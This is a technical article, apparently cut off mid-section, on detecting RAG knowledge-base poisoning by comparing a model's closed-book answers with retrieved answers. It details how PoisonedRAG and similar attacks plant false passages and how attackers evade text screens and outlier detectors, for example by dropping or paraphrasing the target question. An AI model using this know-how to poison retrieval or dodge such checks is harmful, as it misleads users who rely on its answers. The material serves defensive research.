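# Detecting a poisoned knowledge base from how often retrieval contradicts a model's own answers

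## Retrieval, poisoned documents and the idea of counting disagreements

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches passages from a collection of documents and gives them to a language model together with a question. Search engines, customer-support assistants and company help desks use RAG because a language model on its own has only the knowledge it picked up in training. However, anyone who can write to the collection can influence the answers. Deliberately exploiting this weakness is called corpus poisoning, and it is hard to catch by inspecting one answer at a time. An alternative is to count, across many answers, how often the documents contradict what the model would have answered without them. If the count rises well above its usual level, a poisoned collection is one possible cause.

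### How a RAG system answers

*RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard system as a document collection, a retriever and a language model. The collection, usually called the corpus or knowledge base, may mix public text, such as Wikipedia or Reddit pages, with private text, such as a hospital's patient records. All users' questions draw on the same corpus.

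Before any question arrives, an encoder (itself a small neural network) turns each document into an embedding vector, a list of numbers built so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a user asks something, the system turns the question into a vector too. The retriever then gives each document d a score for the question q,

score(q, d) = sim(f(q), g(d)),

where f and g are the encoders for questions and documents and sim is a measure of closeness between two vectors, such as the cosine of the angle between them. The k documents with the highest scores form the retrieved set. The number k is small, often 5 or 10, even when the corpus holds millions of texts. Finally the system puts the retrieved set and the question into a single prompt, and the language model writes an answer.

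This procedure does not test whether a passage is true. The retriever ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question, and a false passage on the right subject resembles it as closely as a true one. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) describes the result as a security dependency, meaning that the answer is only as reliable as the text the system retrieves.

### Two answers to one question

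*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" as its running example. There are two ways to get an answer to this question from a RAG system.

One way to get an answer is to ask the language model without attaching any passages, so that it relies only on its weights, the numerical parameters fixed by training. This gives the internal answer, which researchers also call closed-book or parametric. In this example, it is Sam Altman. The internal answer may be wrong, since the training data may be out of date or may never have covered the fact, in which case models often produce a plausible guess. But nobody can change it by editing documents in the corpus.

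The other way to get an answer is through the retriever. In Zou and colleagues' example, the corpus holds one passage about Altman, chief executive since 2019, and another about Tim Cook, who became chief executive of Apple in 2011. The passage about Cook shares several words with the question but doesn't help answer it. The retrieved answer is the one that the retrieved passages support. Here it is Sam Altman, the same as the model's own answer.

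The reply that a user sees can draw on both the model's own knowledge and the retrieved passages. When the two conflict, models often follow the passages if these are coherent and sound authoritative, according to earlier research cited in *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026). Stronger and newer models may resist more. This deference is mostly desirable, because RAG is meant to let a fresh document override outdated knowledge. But the model has already settled any conflict by the time it gives its final reply, so the conflict is hard to detect there. A monitor does better to obtain the internal answer and the retrieved answer separately and compare them.

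A single contradiction is weak evidence of poisoning, because a legitimate update to the corpus can also cause one. If OpenAI appointed a new chief executive tomorrow and someone added the announcement to the corpus, the model's internal answer would still be Sam Altman, but the retrieved answer would be the new name.

### Planting documents

Corpus poisoning means planting or altering documents in the corpus so that the system gives wrong answers. (The *RAG Poisoning* entry in MITRE D3FEND, a public catalogue of attacks and defences, has a wider definition that includes hidden instructions to the model.) The attacker only needs write access to a source that feeds the corpus, which a surprising number of people have. They don't need access to the model, the retriever or anyone's account.

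Anyone can edit Wikipedia or put up a web page. Zou and colleagues cite what they call a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* illustrates what blog posts can do with the case of Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter who got chatbots to present him as journalism's champion hot dog eater. Private corpora are less exposed but still vulnerable. Zhurekbay and colleagues list company wikis, shared documentation and material imported from third parties as points of entry, and an insider can write to all of these. The operator of a RAG system usually controls the retriever, the model and the prompt, but has much less control over who writes the source documents.

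Research on the attack in its present form starts with PoisonedRAG, which first circulated in February 2024 and which *TRIS* (2026), a paper on a defence, calls the first systematic demonstration. Zou and colleagues began from two conditions that a planted text has to meet. The retriever must fetch it for the target question, and the model must give the attacker's chosen answer after reading it. Their solution was to build each text from two pieces, one for each condition. To sway the model they had GPT-4 write a short passage of about 30 words in support of the wrong answer, for instance an account of how Tim Cook left Apple to run OpenAI. To attract the retriever they simply put the target question in front of that passage, on the reasoning that nothing resembles a question more than the question itself. This version requires no knowledge of the retriever at all. (A second version, for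 attackers who can inspect the retriever, tunes the opening words by computation, and did about equally well.)

The preprint of the same work, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), gives the full results for 100 target questions on each of three corpora, which held 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts. The researchers planted five texts for each target question, and the retriever returned five passages. With Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the target questions, respectively. Without the attack, it answered 70%, 80% and 83% correctly. On the smallest corpus, built from Wikipedia, the attack succeeded 97% of the time when the researchers planted the question and the passage together, 69% with the passage alone and 3% with the question alone.

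The share of retrieved passages that were planted matters more for monitoring than the success rates do. On the same corpus, that share was 96% for the target questions. Five false texts among 2.7 million filled nearly the whole retrieved set, so a check on a single target question has hardly any genuine text to compare them with.

Later work has reported both lower success rates and more worrying ones. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks under the same conditions. The simple version of PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of target questions from a standard dataset, but on only 11% after they added many more texts containing the correct answers, which crowded planted texts out of the retrieved set. A corpus that covers each fact many times is therefore harder to poison than one that covers it once, and a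 company wiki is probably more often the second kind. Zhurekbay and colleagues limited the attacker to one planted document per question and counted only questions that the clean system had answered correctly. The five attacks they tried still succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on between 29% and 91% of questions, depending on the attack and the dataset.

Criminals have also used the idea, at least against chatbots that search the open web. In Help Net Security's *AI chatbot recommendations lure users to cryptojacking malware sites* (2026), Microsoft's researchers described cases from April 2026 in which people asked chatbots where to download common software and got links to sites that attackers controlled. Microsoft called this consistent with poisoned AI search results, which does not prove that poisoning was the cause. In September 2026, according to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI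 scam as tech giants deny liability*, security researchers found scammers planting false customer-service numbers on public pages, where chatbots picked them up. The campaign targeted 374 brands, but IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* cautions that this is the security firm's own count, not an independent one.

### Counting contradictions over a batch

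The simplest monitor takes a batch of questions, obtains the internal answer and the retrieved answer to each, and checks whether the two contradict each other. The disagreement rate, r, is the fraction of questions on which they do. The monitor raises an alarm if r is well above the clean reference rate, r0, which is the rate expected when the corpus is not poisoned. The operator has to measure r0 beforehand, on a corpus that there is good reason to trust.

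A toy batch of ten questions shows the arithmetic. The questions are ordinary, but the model's answers and the attack are invented. Italics mark a retrieved answer that contradicts the model's own.

| Question | Internal answer | Retrieved answer, clean corpus | Retrieved answer, poisoned corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the CEO of OpenAI? | Sam Altman | Sam Altman | *Tim Cook* |
| How many episodes are in season 4 of *Chicago Fire*? | 23 | 23 | *24* |
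| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra |
| When did the Berlin Wall fall? | 1989 | 1989 | 1989 |
| Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | George Eliot | George Eliot | George Eliot |
| How many known moons has Saturn? | 146 | *274* | *274* |
| What is the highest mountain in Africa? | Kilimanjaro | Kilimanjaro | Kilimanjaro |
| What is the chemical symbol for tungsten? | W | W | W |
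| Who painted *Guernica*? | Pablo Picasso | Pablo Picasso | *Georges Braque* |
| Who directed *The Third Man*? | Orson Welles | *Carol Reed* | *Carol Reed* |

Retrieval from the clean corpus contradicts the model's own answers twice. The imaginary model learned its count of Saturn's moons before astronomers recognised another 128 in 2025, and it confuses the director of *The Third Man* with one of the film's stars. The corpus is right in both cases. The clean reference rate for this batch is therefore r0 = 2/10 = 0.2. Real rates vary a good deal with the model and the questions, but there is no reason to expect them to be zero.

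The attacker then plants documents that change three of the retrieved answers. The hit share, h, is the share of questions in a batch for which poison has changed the retrieved answer, so here h = 3/10 = 0.3. All three retrieved answers previously agreed with the model's own answers and now disagree, so the disagreement rate rises to r = 5/10 = 0.5.

Someone who looked at the *Chicago Fire* question on its own would have little to go on. It comes from Zhurekbay and colleagues, whose planted passage explains that older summaries arrived at 23 by counting a two-part finale as one episode. That is just the sort of thing a genuine correction would contain. The contradiction over Saturn's moons, where the corpus really is the better source, looks no different from the outside. The monitor does not try to decide between them. It registers only that a batch which used to produce two contradictions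 now produces five. (With ten questions such a jump could still be an accident of which questions happened to come up, so a usable batch has to be much larger.)

A batch of questions can reveal poisoning that a single question cannot, because all the questions share one corpus. Stale facts and errors in the model's memory produce a fairly steady background of contradictions, as long as the model, the corpus and the mix of questions stay roughly the same. An attacker with write access to the corpus can change many retrieved answers at once, and those changes all appear in the same count. Planting documents does not affect the model's weights, so its internal answers stay the same and provide a fixed point of comparison, even though some of them are wrong.

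In *UniC-RAG*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how many answers one such cause can affect. They sorted the target questions by similarity into groups of about equal size, then optimised one text per group so that the retriever would return it for every question in the group. With 100 planted texts in corpora of millions, they attacked between 500 and 2,000 questions at once, or 5 to 20 per text, and succeeded on more than 90% of them. The attack requires access to the retriever's parameters, though many retrievers are public. Unlike those in the toy batch, the planted texts were meant to make the system give out a malicious link or refuse to answer. A refusal doesn't contradict any answer, so these results show that a few documents can affect a great many answers, but they don't show that counting contradictions would have caught this attack.

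By the same arithmetic, an attacker with few targets barely changes the disagreement rate. If the attacker targets ten questions and users ask ten thousand different ones equally often, the hit share across the whole set is 0.001. Even if all ten answers change from agreement to contradiction, the disagreement rate rises only from 0.2 to 0.201.

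## Why checks on a single question fail when poison fills the retrieved set

Most published defences inspect the passages retrieved for each question and try to discard the bad ones, which is more direct than counting contradictions over a batch of questions. Some screen for text that reads oddly, some look for passages that differ from their neighbours, and others take a vote among passages or models. All of these do well in some experiments but badly when planted passages fill the retrieved set.

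### How a tiny campaign becomes a majority

The five texts that PoisonedRAG planted for each question made up about 0.0002% of its smallest corpus. Their effect on an answer depends on a different fraction, which Li, Guo and Xu (2027), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, define for a question q as

ρ(q) = m(q) / k,

where k is again the size of the retrieved set and m(q) is how many of its passages the attacker planted. Because the attacker writes for the very question that the retriever is matching, ρ can be close to 1 while the poisoned share of the corpus is close to zero.

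Li and colleagues measured how often this happens using Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia. For each question, they had a language model write three passages that supported the same false claim in different words. The retriever returned five passages, which included at least one planted passage in 94.1% of cases and all three, a majority, in 52.9%. This setup favored the attacker because the researchers added the planted passages directly to a shortlist of 50 candidates instead of making them compete for a place on it. When they put the passages into the corpus itself, the two figures fell to 76.6% and 19.9%. But among questions for which poison was retrieved, the undefended system still gave the attacker's answer to 51%, compared with 58% in the shortlist setup.

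Many defences assume an honest majority, meaning that the attacker controls fewer than half of the passages retrieved for a question (ρ < 1/2). Distributed computing uses a similar assumption, that honest machines outvote faulty ones. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) state the assumption formally for RAG in *RAGSentinel* and prove that their filter removes every poisoned passage if the assumption holds and poisoned and genuine passages lie far enough apart in the filter's measurements. An operator can't check the assumption from the size of the corpus or the number of people who write to it. PoisonedRAG reached an average ρ of 0.96 in a corpus of millions of texts.

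### Screening the text

The simplest check is to examine each passage on its own. One version measures perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly, as with gibberish. Researchers often grade such detectors by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned item a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

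In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) quote figures from the original PoisonedRAG work, where the perplexity filter had an AUROC of 0.25 on one corpus and 0.12 on another. It did worse than guessing because a language model had written the planted passages, which read more smoothly than genuine text. A filter for exact duplicates removed nothing because the model had worded each passage differently.

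Mohanty and colleagues also built their own screen, which gives each document a suspicion score and blocks it at 0.5 or above. All 500 PoisonedRAG passages scored exactly 0.5, solely because each one opened with the target question word for word. When the researchers left out the question and gave each document an ordinary title, all 500 got through. The change lowered the attack's success rate against an undefended system from 79% to 56%, but it required no skill and no access to the retriever.

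Other kinds of poison leave even fewer traces. Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, tested an "evaluation agent" that looks for telltale phrases, strange formatting, contradictions within and between documents, and outliers. They altered 30% of the documents in two small corpora. One came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the other held 40 rules for writing secure software. The table gives the agent's recall, the share of poisoned cases it flagged.

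| Alteration | Recall, TruthfulQA | Recall, secure coding |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction injection: add an order to override other text | 100% | 100% |
| Contradiction: add a statement that denies the original | 53% | 0% |
| Subtle manipulation: add false qualifiers | 20% | 0% |
| Entity swap: replace a name or number in place | 0% | 58% |
| A random mixture of these | 40% | 8% |

Each TruthfulQA run had only about 15 poisoned cases, so the true rate behind the 53% could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 75%. In some of the missed cases, the altered document may never have reached the retrieved set. Overall, the agent caught blunt commands and mostly missed subtle changes of fact. The 58% for entity swaps is weak evidence of an exception, because fewer than a third of the agent's alarms in that run were correct. Giri and colleagues conclude that catching edits made in place requires outside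 knowledge of the world.

The agent's formula also suggests what would happen if poison took over the whole retrieved set. It computes a trust score

T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P),

where F measures how strongly the retrieved documents support the model's answer, C measures how well they agree with each other, and P is the estimated probability of poison. The agent distrusts an answer if T is below 0.5. As a worked example, suppose that all five passages contain the same swapped name and the model repeats it. The passages then support the answer and agree with each other, so take F = C = 1. With P = 0.32, roughly what the agent assigned to entity swaps, T = 0.4 + 0.35 + 0.17 = 0.92. Clean cases with the same language model averaged about 0.83.

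### Looking for the odd one out

Outlier detectors compare the retrieved passages with each other. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested six detectors. The best two used the retriever's own scores, one measuring the gap between scores within the retrieved set and the other their spread. Dahal and Xiong set both to raise a false alarm on about 1% of clean sets.

The PoisonedRAG attack was tested on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from more than one Wikipedia article. With one planted passage per question, the attacker's answer appeared in 60 outputs, and each detector flagged 59 of them. With five planted passages per question, all five retrieved passages were planted. The attacker's answer appeared in 96 outputs, and neither detector flagged any. The AUROC of both detectors fell from 0.999 with one planted passage to 0.46 with five, slightly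 worse than guessing. Even with the threshold loosened to allow 20% false alarms, no detector flagged more than 4 of the 96.

A lone planted passage stands out because it matches the question much better than the genuine passages. When all five passages are planted and match equally well, there is no contrast to measure. A third detector, which treated a low minimum score as suspicious, had an AUROC of 0.000 with five planted passages. It scored every poisoned set as less suspicious than every clean one, presumably because a clean set often includes a passage or two of doubtful relevance. Reversing the rule would catch this attack perfectly, but Dahal and Xiong did not do so because that would have meant tuning the detector on the attack it was supposed to discover.

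RAGSentinel uses a more elaborate comparison. It feeds the question and one passage at a time to a separate encoder, records how far each passage shifts the encoder's internal state, and subtracts the average shift. This leaves a vector zᵢ for passage i. The filter then finds the geometric median of these vectors, the point c with the smallest total distance to all of them:

c = argminₓ Σᵢ ‖x − zᵢ‖.

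The filter discards passages that lie far from the geometric median, c, or have few close neighbours. The geometric median is a sensible choice because a minority of extreme points cannot drag it far. But its position doesn't depend on which passages are genuine, so once planted passages are in the majority, c lies near them and the genuine passages become the outliers.

Quan and colleagues' filter kept attack success below 14% when one or two of the ten retrieved passages were planted. When about four were planted, the attacker's answers outnumbered the correct ones. The filter assumes an honest majority, but in practice it broke down while about six of the ten passages were still honest.

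### Taking a vote

A system can also ask the model to answer from each passage separately and then take the most common answer, so one persuasive passage cannot sway how the model reads the others. Li and colleagues tested two defences of this type, RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, which behaved identically in their setup. The attacker's answer won 23% of the time when one of the five retrieved passages was planted, 52% with two and 59% with three. Two planted passages can be enough because genuine passages often fail to answer the question or answer it in different ways, so the planted answer can still be the most common.

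Mohanty and colleagues put the vote to several models instead. Their system, TriShieldRAG, has three stages, of which the text screen described above is the first. The second scores each remaining passage as

trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

and drops it if the result is below 0.35. Provenance is a rating of the source, consistency is the overlap in wording with the other retrieved passages, and relevance is the retriever's score. In the third stage, three models from different companies (Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2) read the same surviving passages and answer the question. The system accepts an answer that at least two of them give. Otherwise it drops the least trusted third of the passages, retrieves again and holds one more vote.

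The TriShieldRAG tests used the full Natural Questions corpus of 2,681,468 passages, with 100 target questions and five PoisonedRAG texts for each. The defence cut the original attack's success rate from 79% to 1%, almost entirely because of its text screen. When the poisoned texts left out the opening question, 62% of attacks succeeded with TriShieldRAG and 56% with no defence. On HotpotQA, the rates were 85% and 86%, so the safest reading is that the defence was useless against this version of the attack, not that it generally does harm.

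Mohanty and colleagues then tested how the vote responds to poison by assembling sets of five retrieved passages by hand, with zero to five of them planted. For the planted passages, they used the documents that evade the screen. Agreement in the table is the average share of the panel that voted for the leading answer.

| Planted passages out of 5 | Attack success | Panel agreement |
|---|---|---|
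| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

Agreement among the models falls from 0.94 with no poison to 0.84 at 80% poison, then rises to 0.96 when every passage is planted and nearly every attack succeeds. These are single runs on 100 questions, so the difference between 0.94 and 0.96 means little, but agreement is no lower under complete poisoning than under none. Mohanty and colleagues call agreement "anti-correlated" with correctness, which goes too far, since agreement has little correlation with attack success over the six rows. Disagreement is a sign that the retrieved set mixes clean and planted passages, so it fades when all of them are planted.

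The models come from three vendors and have different training, but they all read the same five passages. False passages therefore mislead them together, so their answers are not as independent as intended. On several questions, Claude gave the correct answer or pointed out that the evidence was contradictory, but the two smaller models outvoted it.

The trust score has a similar weakness. Passages written to support one false claim share a lot of vocabulary, so the consistency term can start to score them higher before they are a majority. Mohanty and colleagues expected this crossover at ρ = 0.5 on every dataset, based on counting passages alone, but measured it at 0.21 on Natural Questions, 0.25 on HotpotQA and 0.56 on MS-MARCO, a corpus of web passages. When four of the five passages were planted, the most trusted passage was a planted one on 32% of Natural Questions queries and 63% of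 HotpotQA queries. This happened even though the experiment greatly helped the defence by labelling the planted documents as coming from a bad source, which a real attacker would be very unlikely to do.

### Where single-question checks work

Such checks can still be useful, because the attacker often doesn't get a majority. When Li and colleagues placed their passages in the corpus itself, this was true in four out of five cases. Poisoning is also much less effective when many genuine texts compete with the poison, as in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. An operator can create some of this competition by retrieving more passages. Five planted passages can fill a retrieved set of five, but only a tenth of a set of 50. Dilution isn't enough by itself, as the original PoisonedRAG attack still succeeded 41% of the time when 50 passages were retrieved.

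*TRIS* (the Tri-Layer Retrieval Integrity Sieve) retrieves 50 passages and filters them. Layer 1 groups the passages by meaning and keeps the largest group. Layer 2 discards passages whose opening words repeat the question. An optional Layer 3 has a language model answer the question from memory, then discards passages that clearly contradict that answer and show no signs of a legitimate update. Using mainly the first two layers, the system reduced attack success from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO.

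Layer 2 accounted for most of the reduction, cutting attack success on Natural Questions to 4% by itself. It checks each passage by its own wording, so it doesn't need most passages to be clean. Attack success stayed at 4% as the number of planted passages rose from 6 to 20 per question, but with 25 questions that is only one success each time, and 20 passages out of 50 are still a minority.

When the same system retrieved only five passages, the attacks succeeded 85% to 93% of the time. *TRIS* attributes this to the clustering, which is unreliable with so few passages. A fallback rule may also have contributed. If the filters discard every passage, the system returns to the unfiltered set, which would restore all the poison after Layer 2 had correctly identified it. Layer 2 is also easy to evade. When the attacker paraphrased the opening question, attack success on Natural Questions rose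 to 32%. Turning on Layer 3, which consults the model's memory, reduced it to 15%.

Li and colleagues take the opposite approach to outlier detection and treat close similarity as the warning sign. Their filter, CoordGuard, scores each pair of passages i and j as

W(i, j) = S(i, j) × min(sᵢ, sⱼ),

where S(i, j) is the similarity between the two passages and sᵢ is the similarity of passage i to the question. It removes the group with the strongest links of this kind. With up to three planted passages out of five, this reduced attack success from 58% to 17%. But genuine passages about one fact also resemble each other, and the filter intervened on about 90% of clean questions. Accuracy on a clean corpus fell from 33% to 19%. A milder setting kept accuracy at 31.5% but let through 33% of attacks.

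CoordGuard therefore works in some cases where most of the retrieved passages are poisoned, but it compares each pair of passages with the typical pair in the same set. If all five passages were planted, it would have no genuine pairs to compare with. It would probably remove some of the poison and pass on the rest.

### Why the evidence has to come from outside

In Dahal and Xiong's experiment with five planted passages, a keyword-based vote among the passages reduced the outputs containing the attacker's answer only from 96 to 91. TrustRAG, which filters passages and then weighs what remains against the model's own memory, reduced them to 32. The experiment used adapted versions of both defences and did not separate the effect of TrustRAG's filter from that of the model's memory. Still, every retrieved passage was planted, so the vote had no genuine passages to count, whereas TrustRAG could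 draw contrary information from the model's memory, which the attacker had not written.

A check that uses only a question q and its retrieved set R is a function D(q, R). Two corpora could return the same five passages for the same question, with the passages true in one case and invented by an attacker in the other. Because the inputs are identical, D must flag both sets or neither. An attacker who fills the retrieved set can aim for this situation by writing passages that a genuine corpus could have contained.

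A fully poisoned set can be perfectly consistent with itself, so reliable evidence against it has to come from outside the set, such as from the model's internal answer or from statistics on which documents the retriever returns across many questions. Actual attackers may not achieve that consistency. They leave the question at the top of a passage or make all five passages suspiciously relevant, and a good check can exploit these habits for as long as they last.

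## Measuring disagreement on one question

For each question, a monitor has to compare the retrieved passages with the model's internal answer and record one of three results: agree, disagree or no answer. It does this in four steps.

1. Send the question to the model in a fresh call with no passages attached. The reply is the internal answer.
2. Run the retriever, then give the model the question and the retrieved set in another fresh call and ask for the answer that these passages support. The reply is the retrieved answer.
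3. Check whether the two answers contradict each other, meaning that they cannot both be true. "Kilimanjaro" and "Mount Kilimanjaro, in Tanzania" differ in wording but don't contradict.
4. Record agree or disagree, or no answer if either call failed to produce one.

Neither call produces the reply that the user sees, so the monitor can run later on a sample of questions without slowing the system down.

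### Source conflict and answer change

Researchers use "conflict" for two different measurements. Source conflict compares the internal answer with what the passages support, as in *ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Answer change compares the internal answer with the model's final reply once the passages are in its prompt. *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) measured answer change and counted a conflict only when one of the two answers was correct.

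*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that helps separate the two. A user asks whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and the retrieved passage repeats the common misconception that it does. Suppose the model's internal answer is no.

| Situation | Passages support | Final reply | Source conflict | Answer change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
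| Model follows the false passage | Yes | Yes | Disagree | Disagree |
| Model ignores the false passage | Yes | No | Disagree | Agree |
| Irrelevant passage confuses the model | Nothing | Yes | No answer | Disagree |

A model that ignores the false passage serves the user well, but the poison is still in the corpus, and only source conflict detects it. The case in the last row is also realistic. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites earlier research in which, over 60% of the time, models disregarded what they had learned when a passage came with the question, even an irrelevant one.

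The disagreement rate r therefore counts source conflicts, because the monitor is supposed to reveal the state of the corpus. Counting answer changes instead would save a call, since the system writes the final reply anyway, and would more closely reflect the harm to users.

### When models follow the passages

The gap between the two measures depends on how often the model follows a passage that contradicts its own answer. Earlier studies seemed to disagree about this. In one, models kept their own answer 47% of the time, while in another they switched to the passage's answer 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the quality of the passages. Swapping a name in an existing text leaves clues that still fit the original name, whereas a false passage written from scratch has no such clues.

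To separate out other causes, Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 questions from PopQA, a dataset of facts about entities that range from famous to obscure. Each question came with one sentence asserting a false answer. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the models adopted the false answer. The last two rows come from a separate test with 100 questions.

| Situation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek V3 |
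|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False sentence placed before the question | 99 | 98 | 98 | 85 | 96 |
| False sentence shown after the model has answered from memory | 85 | 84 | 96 | 73 | 53 |
| Instruction to use only the document | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Instruction to use the model's own knowledge, false sentence visible | 8 | 6 | 12 | 51 | 71 |

An ordinary RAG prompt most resembles the top row, where answer change would capture nearly every source conflict, but the share it captures depends on the prompt. In the toy batch with r = 0.5, the answer-change rate would be 0.49 for a model that followed 98% of contradicting passages and 0.27 for one that followed 53%. An operator could therefore nearly halve the rate by rewriting the system prompt, with no change to the corpus.

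Familiarity also matters, at least when a model has first answered from memory. In that case, Claude switched to the false answer on 95% of the obscure facts but only 72% of the well-known ones, and GPT-5.5's results were almost identical. Answer change would therefore tend to miss more of the poison about well-known subjects.

The instruction to use only the document gave the same result with every model, so it is a good way to obtain the retrieved answer. However, the documents were single, blunt sentences. A model given five long passages that partly contradict each other has more room to choose between answers.

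### Keeping the two answers apart

Asking for both answers in one prompt, one from the passages and one from memory, might save computation but can hide poisoning. With the false sentence in the prompt, models told to rely on their own knowledge still repeated it between 6% and 71% of the time (bottom row of the table). Each time that happens on a poisoned question, the answer supposedly from memory matches the planted one, and the monitor records agreement.

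Copying at those rates would shrink the rise in disagreement in the toy batch, where poison had changed three answers in ten. With clean internal answers, the disagreement rate rose by 0.30. If 6% of the internal answers on poisoned questions copied the poison, the expected rise would be 0.28. If 71% did, it would be 0.09.

Contamination also runs the other way. GPT-5.5 followed 98% of false sentences when it saw them at once but 84% after stating its own answer in the same conversation. An internal answer left in the conversation can thus distort the retrieved answer. In a single conversation, the internal answer has to come first, because nothing can make the model unread a passage. Two fresh calls are better still, and then the order no longer matters. (Eliciting knowledge first can help the final reply as well: Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, raised one model's correct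 answers on wrong contexts from 8% to 67% this way, on questions it could answer unaided.)

Chen and colleagues' own method, Context-Driven Decomposition (CDD), does not keep the answers apart. It takes the model through five steps:

1. State the answer that the retrieved context implies.
2. State the model's own answer.
3. Compare the two.
4. If they conflict, isolate the premise responsible and check it against established history or science.
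5. Resolve the conflict and give a final answer.

The first three steps are close to what a monitor needs, but the model already has the context when it states its own answer. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation and propose asking for that answer in a separate call without the context.

CDD was tested with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2,250 questions, each paired with an original context and one altered to mislead. On the altered contexts, CDD raised accuracy from 63.0% with standard RAG to 78.1%. On the originals, it lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.2%. By these figures, using CDD on every question would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 54% of contexts were misleading, which is far more than most operators should expect.

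Another test raises doubts about using a model's own reasoning to detect a conflict. Chen and colleagues inserted a false statement into that reasoning, saying that no conflict existed and that the model would trust the context. Accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0% with Gemini but barely changed with three Claude models. The comparison written in the reasoning evidently had little influence on the Claude models' answers. A monitor avoids this problem by comparing two stored replies itself.

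### Guesses and missing answers

Wrong guesses from the model raise the reference rate of disagreement on a clean knowledge base without helping to detect poisoning. One way to spot these guesses is to sample the model's own answer several times, because guesses tend to vary more between samples than answers the model has learned.

Huang and colleagues asked each question n times without passages, took the most frequent answer as the model's belief and discarded the question if that answer appeared fewer than n/2 times. Pham and Tran ran the model six times and used the number of runs that produced a statement as a signal of confidence. A monitor could similarly drop questions that the model answers inconsistently, or report them separately.

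This filter requires several calls per question and shrinks the batch. Of 7,314 deduplicated questions from Natural Questions, Huang and colleagues kept 3,582 after this filter and a check by two other models. Repetition also doesn't prove that an answer is true. If the imaginary model in the toy batch names Orson Welles as the director of *The Third Man* every time, its error passes the filter.

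An alternative is to let the model decline. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, ask the model what it knows in one call and tell it to write "I don't know" if it is uncertain. Wang and colleagues let the model write either one passage from memory or none. In their tests it wrote an average of 0.69 passages per question, so it wrote none for about 31% of questions.

How to handle these missing answers is partly a matter of convention. Suppose a clean batch of 1,000 questions contains 310 without an internal answer, 138 disagreements and 552 agreements. The disagreement rate is 138/690 = 0.20 among questions with two answers and 138/1,000 = 0.14 among all questions. Either rate works as long as the clean reference rate uses the same denominator.

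Leaving out missing answers is safer, because otherwise a model update that made refusals more common would lower the rate by itself. The operator should still log them and note which call failed. A jump in retrieved sets that yield no answer is also a warning sign, since some attackers try to make the system refuse.

### Deciding whether two answers contradict

String matching takes the least computation of the tests. Chen and colleagues convert answers to lower case, strip punctuation and map known aliases to one name before comparing them. Jeripity Venkata looks for one answer inside the other, ignoring case and any word shorter than six characters, and warns that this can miss short surnames. String matching works well for names and numbers but poorly for full sentences, and it counts "George Eliot" and "Mary Ann Evans" as a contradiction unless someone has listed the alias.

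Comparing two answers by their embedding vectors handles paraphrase better, but it measures similarity, and similar answers can still contradict each other. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAGuard* that their test may miss a false date one year off because it is too close to the true one. The test could also miss the planted claim that season 4 of *Chicago Fire* has 24 episodes instead of 23.

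Entailment models are trained on a task closer to this one, which is to predict whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. ReliabilityRAG, one of the voting defences, uses an entailment model to find contradictions among retrieved passages, according to *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). A monitor should include the question in each text it compares, because "23" and "24" contradict each other only as answers to the same question.

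A general language model can also act as judge. Huang and colleagues used two, GPT-4o and GLM-4-plus, and accepted a conflict only if both models detected one. This reduces false contradictions but discards some real ones. *Rethinking All Evidence* (2025) describes a smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, trained to detect and summarise conflicts between internal and retrieved evidence.

Judges can be poor at measuring disagreement. In a version of CDD that uses less compute, Gemini scored how clearly a context contradicted its estimated answer, and the full method ran only when the score was high. The threshold selected 30% of the questions with altered contexts. Accuracy was about one percentage point higher than it would have been if 30% had been selected at random.

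### How a judge's errors distort the rate

Two numbers describe a judge. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of real contradictions that it marks as contradictions. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of non-contradicting pairs that it correctly lets pass. If the true disagreement rate is r, the judge will on average report

r_obs = Se × r + (1 − Sp)(1 − r).

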